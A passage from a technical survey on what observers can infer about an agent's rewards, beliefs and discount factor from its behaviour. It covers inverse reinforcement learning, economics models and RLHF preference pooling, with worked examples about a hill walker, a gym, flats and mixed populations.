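Even if the observer knows the beliefs and the discount factor, 10 numbers cannot determine 20 rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains open. Choose any number v(s) for each situation, to serve as the long-run value of being there. Exactly one reward function then produces both the observed policy and those values:

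R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The observer can choose all 10 values freely, and every choice fits the policy perfectly.

### Potential shaping

Any two of these reward functions differ by a *potential shaping* term. Take a reward function R and any function h that gives a number to each situation, and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The agent now pays h(s) when it acts in a situation and receives the discounted h(s′) of the situation it reaches. At the next step it pays h(s′) again, which cancels what it has just received. Over a whole path only the first payment remains, and the agent makes that payment whatever it does. In terms of long-run value,

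Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s)

Every action in a situation loses the same amount, so the differences between actions don't change, and neither does the policy. The argument also holds for Boltzmann-rational and optimal agents. But the cancellation depends on T. If the environment changes, the average h(s′) after an action changes too, and the two reward functions may no longer predict the same behaviour.

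For example, a walker at the foot of a hill can climb or go home. Climbing is worth −2 in itself and leads to a view worth 4 one step later, while going home is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, climbing has a long-run value of −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6, so with β = 1 the walker climbs 83% of the time.

The simplest reward function that fits this behaviour comes from setting every v(s) to zero, which leaves R = ln π. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It makes climbing worth ln 0.83 = −0.18 and going home worth ln 0.17 = −1.78. At the top there is only one thing to do, look at the view, so its probability is 1 and its reward is ln 1 = 0. A walker with these rewards also climbs 83% of the time, but prefers climbing to going home for its own sake and does not care about the view. This is a noisy version of the greedy chess player, whose reward is for doing what she does. (For a Boltzmann-rational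 agent the estimate needs a small correction, which is to subtract the logarithm of the most likely action's probability in each situation.)

The table shows how often each reward function predicts that the walker will climb after various changes.

| Change | True rewards | R = ln π |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% |
| Someone pays the walker 1 to climb | 93% | 93% |
| The reward for climbing itself halves | 93% | 84% |
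| A landslide cuts off the view | 12% | 83% |

A helper who could offer the walker a free cable car ride to the top would face the same problem. The ride gives the walker a view worth 4 under the true rewards and nothing under the trivial estimate.

### Which predictions survive

Both reward functions lead to the correct prediction about the payment because adding the same known amount to each leaves them differing by the same shaping term. Halving the reward for climbing also halves the shaping term for that one action, so it no longer cancels. The shaping term also fails to cancel after the landslide, because the landslide changes the transition probabilities T.

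A prediction is identified if every reward function that fits the data implies it. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give conditions for identification that cover nearly any change an economist might study. Predictions of behaviour are identified when the change adds a fixed amount to rewards or removes an option. They are generally not identified when the transition probabilities change, and usually not when one group of agents receives another group's rewards. When a particular cost changes by a percentage, they are identified only under restrictive conditions, which the observer has to check against the data.

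Predicting behaviour is also not enough to predict welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a change's effect on welfare can be identified only if its effect on behaviour can be, and sometimes not even then. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues for the same general conclusion, that some predictions hold even though the observer cannot determine the rewards.

### Fixing one reward in each situation

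To predict the rest, the observer needs more assumptions. Economists most often assume that they know the reward of one action, which Rawat and Rust call the anchor action, in every situation. In the example with 10 situations, this assumption supplies 10 rewards and leaves 10 unknown, as many as the policy can determine.

If a₀ is the anchor, the value of a situation is

V(s) = R(s, a₀) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − (1/β) ln π(a₀ | s)

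The last term is large when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, which implies that a better action is available. Writing this equation for every situation gives 10 linear equations in the 10 unknown values. Once the observer has solved them, the formula from Cao and colleagues gives all the other rewards.

Some anchors are easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the value of each further chapter was estimated by assuming that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story. For the walker, setting going home to 0 is correct. But the observer also needs an anchor at the top of the hill, where the only action is to look at the view. If the observer sets that to 0 as well, they infer that climbing is worth 1.6 in itself. The fit is still perfect, so they cannot detect the mistake from the data.

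Economists run into this problem with firms that enter and leave a market. They rarely have data on a firm's scrap value, which is what it recovers when it leaves, so they often set it to zero. This makes entry look less attractive than it is, so the estimated cost of entry has to be too low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. In a numerical example by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, a model of this kind mispredicts the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost, and can even get the direction wrong. For example, if the estimated cost is negative, covering a percentage of it takes money away from firms that enter.

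The same paper tests such assumptions on American farmland. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of fields as a measure of long-run value, which choices alone do not determine, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. The corrected and uncorrected models predicted the same land-use response to a lasting change in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax. The correction assumes that the land market prices fields at what they are worth to their owners.

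An observer with no credible anchor can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, calculate the highest and lowest predictions consistent with both the data and mild assumptions, such as positive costs. They apply this to a 2007 study of export subsidies, which found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. The ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if scrap values are the same in all circumstances. If scrap values can vary, subsidising the cost of starting might be best.

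Other assumptions can replace an anchor. According to Rawat and Rust, van der Laan and colleagues assume that the average reward under a known policy is zero in every situation. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) uses general restrictions on the shape of the reward function, for example that it rises with some quantity at a decreasing rate.

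### Finding the discount factor

The discount factor γ is one of the 201 unknowns, and the observer cannot determine it from how well a model fits, because once the anchor rewards are fixed, each value of γ has exactly one reward function that reproduces the policy. Researchers often assume a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, object to this because estimates of people's discount factors differ substantially between populations and kinds of choice.

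A common remedy is to find something that changes an agent's future but not its present reward. Abbring and Daljord discuss an American insurance plan for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25% of the cost while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only on reaching $2,510, whereas one who looks ahead cuts back earlier. If a drug is worth the same to the patient at two levels of spending in the 25% range, any difference in purchases at those levels must come from concern about the future.

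Assuming that an action's immediate reward is the same in two situations narrows the agent's discount factor to a set of separate values, which is finite if one rules out values very close to 1. Many researchers thought the assumption identified the discount factor, but Abbring and Daljord prove that the set sometimes has more than one member. In their example, an agent takes the action 50% of the time in one situation and 49% in the other, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain the choices exactly. A reward three steps away counts for 4% of its face value under the first factor and 86% under the second.

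Two values of γ can fit because γ affects the prediction in two ways. It determines how much the agent cares about the next situation, and it also affects how much the possible next situations differ in value, since their values include everything that comes later. An agent that cares little about a large difference can behave like one that cares a lot about a small difference.

The ambiguity disappears if a single later action would erase the effects of the present choice. For example, if a firm replaces an engine next month, it no longer matters whether it serviced the old one this month. The predicted response is then proportional to the discount factor γ, so only one value fits. In other cases the observer can look for a second comparison of the same kind, since the true discount factor has to satisfy both.

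Observing the same agent over time can also work. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a firm that decides at each date whether to repair a machine. Without a repair, a machine in good condition has a 25% chance of being worn at the next date, and a worn one has a 75% chance of still being worn. A repair lowers either chance by 20 percentage points. The firm repairs a good machine 25.2% of the time at the first date, 27.2% at the second and 33.6% at the third.

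The immediate cost and benefit of a repair are the same at every date, so subtracting the log odds of repair at one date from those at another cancels them. The difference that remains is γ multiplied by the change in the value of having a good machine later. Two dates determine only that product, but a third gives another equation, which makes it possible to eliminate the unknown change in value and solve for γ. In the example, the first difference in log odds is −0.106, and a combination of the later choices and the wear probabilities gives −0.132. Dividing the first number by the second gives γ = 0.80.

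The calculation assumes that the firm's rewards stay the same and that the firm knows the wear probabilities, but it assumes nothing about what happens after the third date. If the repair rates never changed, every discount factor would fit them.

### Observing a second environment

The two predictions about the walker diverge after the landslide, so an observer who watches the walker both before and after it can tell which is right. Suppose the walker climbs 12% of the time afterwards. The log-odds of climbing are then −2, which is the value of climbing in itself. Before the landslide they were 1.6. The difference of 3.6 is the discounted value of the view, so with γ = 0.9 the view is worth 4.

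Cao and colleagues prove this in general for maximum causal entropy agents. Two environments identify the reward function, up to adding a constant to every reward, if the environments are *value-distinguishing*. To state the condition, let w and w̃ be functions that each give a number to every situation, and let γ̃ and T̃ belong to the second environment. Suppose that for every situation and action

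w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

The environments are value-distinguishing if the two sides can be equal only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change to the rewards that leaves the policy unchanged in one environment. Any change other than adding a constant therefore alters the policy in at least one environment. The two environments can differ in their transition probabilities, or the observer can watch two agents with the same rewards and different discount factors.

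The condition fails if the agent's actions never affect what happens next. Its choices then depend only on immediate rewards, so changing the environment doesn't help an observer infer the value of the situations themselves. Environments that differ only slightly may satisfy the condition but still give unreliable estimates. Suppose the landslide leaves the walker a 90% chance of reaching the view instead of blocking the path completely. The walker would then climb 77.6% of the time. If the observer overestimated that figure by 2 percentage points, the inferred value of the view would be 2.7 instead of 4. With the path completely blocked, the same error would give 3.8.

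The observer may not need to know the rewards exactly. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that observations from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that what the observer learns carries over to a new environment, even if the rewards remain partly ambiguous.

The method also assumes that the agent knows its environment has changed. A walker who has not heard about the landslide still climbs 83% of the time. An observer who assumes that the walker has heard will conclude that the view is worth nothing and that climbing is worth 1.6 more than going home. An observer can detect a false assumption of this kind when no reward function fits the agent's behavior in both environments. Here one does fit, so the observer does not notice the mistake.

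### Why beliefs and desires trade off

Assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct (rational expectations) removes 180 of the 201 unknowns, because the observer can estimate the transition probabilities from what followed each action and take them as the agent's beliefs.

A wrong assumption about the agent's beliefs does not worsen the fit, because the formula from Cao and colleagues gives a perfectly fitting reward function for any transition probabilities the observer puts into it. The difference between the assumed and actual beliefs becomes an error in the inferred rewards, since an agent's choice depends on how much it values a consequence multiplied by how likely it thinks that consequence is.

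Suppose cloud hides the view half the time, but the walker believes that the view is certain. If the observer knows that the view is worth 4 and wrongly assumes that the walker knows about the cloud, the observer will infer that climbing is worth 1.6 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = −0.2, mistaking the walker's optimism for indifference to effort. An observer who instead knows that climbing is worth −2 will infer that the view is worth 8, twice its true value.

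Beliefs can trade off against the discount factor too. Liu and Lin point out that An and colleagues had already used the same two equations in 2021 to solve for the agent's beliefs, with the discount factor fixed. In the repair example, one firm might have γ = 0.80 and correctly believe that a neglected worn machine has a 75% chance of staying worn. A second firm with γ = 0.90, suitably different rewards and a belief that the chance is 70% would make the same repairs at the same rates on all three dates.

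An observer who knows the agent's goal can reason from it instead of inferring it, as Anderson and colleagues (2025) did in their study of tennis serves. As Rawat and Rust describe the study, the situations are the possible scores within a game and the actions are the directions of serve. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.

Knowing the reward function was not enough to infer the servers' beliefs. In the example with 10 situations, an observer who knew all 20 rewards and the discount factor would have only 10 numbers from which to infer 180 beliefs. Anderson and colleagues therefore also restricted the form the beliefs could take. Rawat and Rust consider both assumptions reasonable. The assumption that the rewards are known suits tennis unusually well, but it could still fail for some players. If a server avoided one direction to protect a sore shoulder, an observer using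 the model would attribute the choice to a belief that the direction was less likely to win.

### Hyperbolic discounting

All these results assume that γ is the same at every step. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to every pattern of discounting, including hyperbolic.

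In their example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later is worth 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining and exercising looks best. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Constant discounting is the only pattern that never produces such reversals.

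The observer therefore has to decide what it means for this person to choose well. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent keeps to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A *naïve* agent does not foresee its change of mind, so it joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and never joins. With constant discounting, all three behave the same way.

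Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to each kind of agent and ask what an observer can infer from its policy. For naïve and sophisticated agents, the ambiguity is a modified form of potential shaping, again with one free number for each situation. This ambiguity is more serious than under constant discounting, where shaping at least preserves the best policy in the environment where the observer collected the data, so a helper who uses the agent's own discount factor can find that policy. With hyperbolic discounting, the modified shaping may change the best policy, so the helper is not guaranteed to find it.

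The gym can show why. The table compares the original rewards with an alternative set, for a naïve agent with β = 1.

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 2 |
| How often the agent joins | 73% | 73% |
| How often it exercises after joining | 27% | 27% |
| Value of exercising over going home, with constant γ = 0.9 | 11 | −0.2 |

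The first person would benefit greatly from exercise but keeps giving in to the temptation to skip it. The second likes being a member and has little to gain from exercising. Encouraging them to exercise would help the first and slightly harm the second. But they behave identically, so even an observer who knows that the agent is naïve, and knows both k and β, cannot tell them apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very common. It arises in any environment that always ends within a limited number of steps and in which the agent can affect the chance of reaching at least one situation. If the agent's weight on a reward one step away differs from the γ the helper wants to use, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under the helper's γ. This also applies to agents with constant discounting. For example, if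 someone discounts at 0.8 and a helper wants to plan for them at 0.95, unlimited observation in one such environment does not guarantee that the helper can find the best plan.

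## Assumptions about the form of the goal

So far, the reward function could give any value to any action in any situation. In practice, observers restrict its form, which removes much of the ambiguity. In the example with 10 situations, the policy's 10 numbers could not determine the 20 rewards. But if the observer assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of three features, such as cost, speed and comfort, only the three weights are unknown, and 10 numbers are usually more than enough to determine them.

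An observer who writes an agent's goal as a fixed sum of rewards usually makes five assumptions: the goal depends only on features the observer has listed, it depends on the present situation rather than on history, its value adds up over time, it stays the same, and it belongs to one agent. When one of these is false, the observer still gets an answer but attributes the behaviour to the wrong thing.

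### Listed features

The usual form is a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Each φ is a feature the observer can measure, and each θ is the weight the agent gives it. Potential shaping remains a problem only if the shaping term is a weighted sum of the listed features. The observer can also use the weights to predict the agent's choices in situations the agent has never faced. Both advantages depend on the list including every feature the agent cares about.

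Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two flats at the same rent. The observer's model includes only rent and size, but the person cares only about quiet and values the quieter flat 2 units more. With β = 1, they pick the quieter flat 88% of the time. The table shows what the observer infers about size, whose true value to this person is zero.

| Pairs in which the larger flat is also the quieter | How often the person takes the larger flat | Inferred value of the extra size |
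|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 75% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 31% | −0.80 |

In the first row the model fits perfectly, and the mistake appears only when the person has to choose between a large noisy flat and a small quiet one. The observer expects them to take the large one 88% of the time, but they take it only 12% of the time. Watching more choices of the original kind only makes the observer more certain of the wrong number. In the third row the inferred value of size happens to be correct, but the person seems to choose at random.

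### Detecting that a feature is missing

Apparent randomness, or a low β, can therefore be a sign that the assumed form of the goal is wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a method on this idea in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot arm inferred β together with the feature weights instead of using a β fixed in advance. If β was low for every possible set of weights, no goal made from the listed features explained what the person did. They fixed the overall size of the weights so that values of β would be comparable.

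The robot's list had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to the table. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot assigned nearly equal probability to all the weights and inferred a low β. A robot in that state can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration.

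The method failed when the unlisted concern coincided with a listed one, as in the first row of the table. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took a direct path regardless of the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low when it used all 12 demonstrations.

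A low β does not prove that a feature is missing. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula rewarded lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the feature was on the robot's list. The robot did infer the right weights from all 12 demonstrations together.

Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to people who push the robot while it is moving. The adapted method compares each push with the smallest one that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. For example, someone who turns a tilted cup upright may also change its height by accident. A robot whose only listed feature is height would normally learn from that change. With the adapted method, it infers a low β because turning a cup is an inefficient way to change its height, so it mostly ignores the push. In a test with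 12 more people, this brought the robot's movements closer to the intended ones when the correction concerned an unlisted feature, and made no significant difference when it concerned a listed one. Participants reported less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding the task. This is unsurprising, because the method makes the robot ignore corrections it cannot explain but does not teach it the missing feature.

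A longer list of features makes an omission less likely but harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that a richer set of possible goals can explain almost any single input fairly well, so the observer needs many more inputs to see that no goal explains them all.

### Goals that depend on history

Observers assume that rewards depend only on the present situation and action because this makes the long-run value Q easy to calculate. It also leaves far fewer values to infer. The agent with 20 combinations of situation and action has only 20 rewards, but if its goal depended on history, each of the about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten combinations could have a different value.

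A person who wants to eat fish exactly once a day might have fish for lunch and meat for dinner on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. An observer who assumes that each choice depends only on whether the meal is lunch or dinner would see fish chosen half the time at each, and infer that the person is indifferent between fish and meat. This predicts fish at both meals on a quarter of all days, but the person never eats fish twice in a day.

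No history-free reward function can express the goal of eating fish at one meal and meat at the other. Let f₁ and m₁ be the rewards for fish and meat at lunch, and f₂ and m₂ those at dinner. The two good days are worth f₁ + m₂ and m₁ + f₂, and the two bad days are worth f₁ + f₂ and m₁ + m₂. The good days together are worth the same as the bad days together, so each good day cannot be worth more than either bad day.

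*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with the same structure to prove that some tasks have no suitable reward function. Another of its examples is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. The paper also gives an efficient way to test whether a suitable reward function exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it after discounting, so requiring acceptable policies to be worth more than unacceptable ones produces a set of linear inequalities. A computer can solve these or show that they have no solution. The paper also reports tests on randomly generated tasks in small environments. Under nearly every condition tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function.

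The observer can handle the fish example by treating "dinner after fish" and "dinner after meat" as separate situations. In principle this works for any goal that depends on history, such as keeping a promise, but the observer has to know which parts of the history matter. Failing to record the promise has much the same effect as leaving a feature off the list.

### Value that does not add up

Adding rewards over time assumes that a gain at one moment can make up for a loss at another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this restricts which preferences a reward function can represent. If an agent has several objectives, a single reward function can represent its ranking of policies only when that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. It cannot represent the preferences of a parent who wants the worse-off of two children to do as well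 as possible. This parent gives the next treat to the child who has had less so far, so over time each child gets about half the treats. An observer who assumes a weighted sum would conclude that the parent would be just as happy to give all the treats to one child.

A sum of rewards generally cannot represent risk aversion either. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000. An observer who assumes they maximize expected dollars would have to conclude that they are making a mistake or think the chance is below 45%. The observer could explain a single choice by giving the second million a smaller reward than the first. But over a series of gambles, the value of the next win depends on how much the person has already won. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of events in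 the same order, their totals differ only by a scale factor and a constant. So the total from one reward function cannot be a risk-averse version of the total from another. Exceptions exist in environments where many of those sequences cannot occur, but a reward function built for such an environment would generally fail elsewhere.

Some goals concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. For example, a hiker may avoid a valley with no way out because they always want to be able to get back to the start. A reward function can represent this goal in any one environment by penalising the valley. If someone then builds a path out, the hiker will be willing to enter the valley, but the inferred penalty will remain.

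These failures can be impossible to detect from behaviour alone. As with the greedy chess player, a reward function may fit the behaviour perfectly yet rank the alternatives wrongly. A helper needs that ranking whenever the agent's preferred option is unavailable.

### Goals that change

An observer who combines choices from different times usually assumes that the agent's preferences stayed the same throughout. Without this assumption, choices from one period would be evidence only about the agent's preferences in that period. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea 90% of the time until their doctor advises against coffee, and 10% of the time afterwards. If the two periods are equally long, the combined record shows coffee half the time, and the observer wrongly infers that the person was indifferent between the two drinks.

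An observer can also mistake a response to some other change for evidence about preferences. For example, if repairs became cheaper while an observer was applying Liu and Lin's method to a firm, the observer would misread the firm's response to the lower price as evidence about γ.

Once someone's preferences change, it is also unclear which ones a helper should serve, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out. Even a perfect record of the changes would not settle this.

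### Many people treated as one

Combining different people's choices creates the same problem as combining one person's choices from before and after their preferences change. Developers of language models combine people's choices on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect many people's comparisons of answers, fit one reward function to them with the Bradley-Terry formula, and train the model to score well on it. A single function is simpler to fit than one for each person, who may supply only a few comparisons.

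Suppose 60% of people value answer A 4 units more than answer B, and the other 40% value B 10 units more than A. The average difference favours B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6. With β = 1, people in the majority choose A 98.2% of the time, and those in the minority almost never do. Over the whole population,

P(A over B) = 0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.589

A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives a difference of ln(0.589/0.411) = 0.36 in favour of A.

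The model gets the order wrong because once a choice is almost certain, a stronger preference barely changes its probability. If the minority preferred B by 100 instead of 10, the fitted difference would still be 0.36. Noisier choices would carry more information about the strength of preferences. At β = 0.1, the observer would infer from the same population that B is ahead by 1.3, close to the true average.

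Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who made the comparison or what instructions they followed. They prove that the fitted model ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats a randomly chosen alternative. In their main analysis people choose without error, which would make A's lead 0.41. In an imaginary example, most users of a college-advice chatbot are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

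Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that it is generally impossible to determine which option has the higher average value, even from unlimited comparisons. In the example, the anonymous data would be identical if everyone preferred A by 0.36.

The fitted ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers people saw. In one example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), two equally common types of people disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the fitted order of the first two. In another example, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones and one third slightly prefer medium ones. The fitted model ranks medium summaries first, although medium summaries have the lowest average value. Shirali and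 colleagues found similar discrepancies when they applied the calculation to a survey of 5,101 people about buying electric cars.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get by comparing the average value a method achieves with the best possible average, when each person's values lie between 0 and 1. If each person supplies one comparison and β = 5, every method has some population for which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average. RLHF can do far worse than this limit. When training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as is usual, the ratio of the best possible average to RLHF's average grows exponentially with β in the worst case. An alternative called Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and its worst case stays close to the limit.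 A typical population may lose much less than these worst cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in real training data, half of it judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, while one trained on both halves did so 25.1% of the time. They then trained models that estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. The ranges were wider, relative to the differences between answers, when the data mixed the two criteria. Penalising answers with a wide range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the best case. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that comparisons alone cannot uniquely determine both an average and a spread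 for each answer, and solves this by adding coarse labels such as "good" and "bad".

### Separating people, and deciding how to combine them

Knowing which answers came from the same person helps distinguish these populations. If each person compared A and B twice, independently, their two answers would agree 98% of the time in the 60/40 population but only 52% of the time in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to make a partial correction to standard training. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long people take to choose, since strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead infers a separate reward function for each new person from a few of their comparisons. This drops the assumption of a single agent but keeps that of listed features, because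 everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features.

Separating people is still not enough to calculate their average preference, because their choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in value. The minority who seem to prefer B by 10 might prefer it by only 1 but choose very reliably, with β = 10. The average would then favour A by 2. The response-time method avoids this problem by assuming that everyone has, in effect, the same β.

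It is also debatable whether the average is the right target. Shirali and colleagues defend it by arguing that many other rules, such as maximising the value to the worst-off group, depend on constants that the comparisons do not determine. But someone who thinks the majority should decide would be content with A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows the majority when a single person judges each comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling never yields a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on the sampling and the fitting method as well as on what people want.

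### Whether one reward function is enough

Even one person at one moment may not have preferences that a single number can represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom. This person's preferences are *incomplete* if they prefer neither country but don't regard them as equally good. If they pick each country half the time, an observer using the Boltzmann formula infers that the two are worth the same to them, and predicts that any small improvement to one country would make them choose it more often. With β = 1, an improvement worth 1 unit should raise that country's share of choices from 50% to 73%, but the choices of a person who cannot compare freedom with security may not change at all.

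Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that reward functions can at best approximate those preferences. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons, such as thinking an act honest or helpful, and may weigh those reasons differently in different contexts. An observer who knows only a person's choices will struggle to predict what that person would endorse in a new situation.

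An observer can represent goals in richer ways, such as keeping several values separate, giving each option a range instead of a number, or using logical rules about sequences of events. But a richer representation usually leaves more explanations open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if the observer allows that an agent may value whole histories, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may have wanted that exact sequence, like the greedy chess player.

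The best defence of a single reward function is therefore that it summarises many choices in a few numbers that can be applied to new choices, which a complete list of someone's comparisons could not do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and think that learning a reward function can be suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. Pooling different people's choices can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The 60/40 population violates this assumption because the majority's preference is mild and the minority's is intense.

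Little is known about how good the approximation is in other cases. Skalse and Abate leave open whether one can bound the regret from replacing a goal that no reward function can express with the closest goal that a reward function can express.

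## Agents that plan with limited computation or are still learning

The optimal and Boltzmann-rational models assume that an agent can work out Q, the long-run value of each action. A chess player cannot, because there are too many possible continuations to examine. People also often act before they know what their options are worth, and find out by trying them. In both cases the mistakes follow a pattern, and an observer who treats them as random noise can misjudge what the agent wants.

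### How to model limited planning

The simplest model gives the agent a *planning horizon*, the number k of actions it looks ahead. Its action values build up one step at a time, starting from Q₀ = 0:

Qₖ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Qₖ₋₁(s′, b)

The agent then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with Qₖ in place of Q. With k = 1 it considers only immediate rewards, so its choices are clearer evidence about those rewards than an optimal agent's choices, which also depend on future rewards. With k = 3 the agent in the corridor ignores the late prize, because collecting it takes four actions.

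This model works badly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. An agent whose horizon is too short values every action at zero and acts at random, while a person would at least head towards the goal. Researchers therefore often add a *heuristic*, a rough estimate of how promising a situation is, such as its straight-line distance from the goal.

Another model stops the agent's search early. In their 2020 study of goal inference, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the agent a random budget of situations to examine before acting, 38 on average in their main tests. The agent picks the next situation to examine with probability

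P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/τ)

where g is the goal, f(s, g) is the cost of reaching s plus a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost, and τ sets how haphazard the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last situation it picked, then searches again from there. It also searches again if something unexpected happens. All the randomness is in the planning, and the agent carries out each partial plan exactly.

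An observer can assume that the agent chooses how much to think, instead of assuming a fixed limit on computation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes this approach, called *resource rationality*, as adding to the agent's utility function a penalty for using cognitive resources. The agent then weighs that penalty against the better results that more thinking could bring.

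Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply the idea to attention. A driver attends to a set C of objects and drives as if nothing else existed. The value of attending to C is

V(s, π_C) − |C|

The first term is the reward the driver would actually get by driving that way, and the second is the number of objects in C. Someone overtaking on a motorway should watch the car ahead and any car in the passing lane. Also watching a parked car lowers the value by 1 without improving the driving. The driver picks C with probability proportional to the exponential of this value plus a bias term, which might represent a Californian's habit of ignoring ice.

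Taken literally, the model requires more of the driver than ordinary planning does, because the driver would have to know how every simplified plan would turn out. The model is more plausible as a description of habits refined by experience.

### Inferring the goal and the budget together

An observer who knows neither the goal g nor the budget k can put both into Bayes' rule:

P(g, k | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(k) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, g, k)

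The product runs over the observed actions. Adding up the result over all budgets gives the probability of each goal.

Suppose a one-way passage begins with a locked door, runs past a silver prize and ends at a second locked door with a gold prize behind it. The agent has one key, and each key works once. It could first fetch a spare key from a side room, which would reduce its total reward by 1. It can take only one prize, and the one it wants is worth 4 to it. The agent wants the gold, but it opens the first door without fetching the spare key, walks past the silver and gets stuck at the second door.

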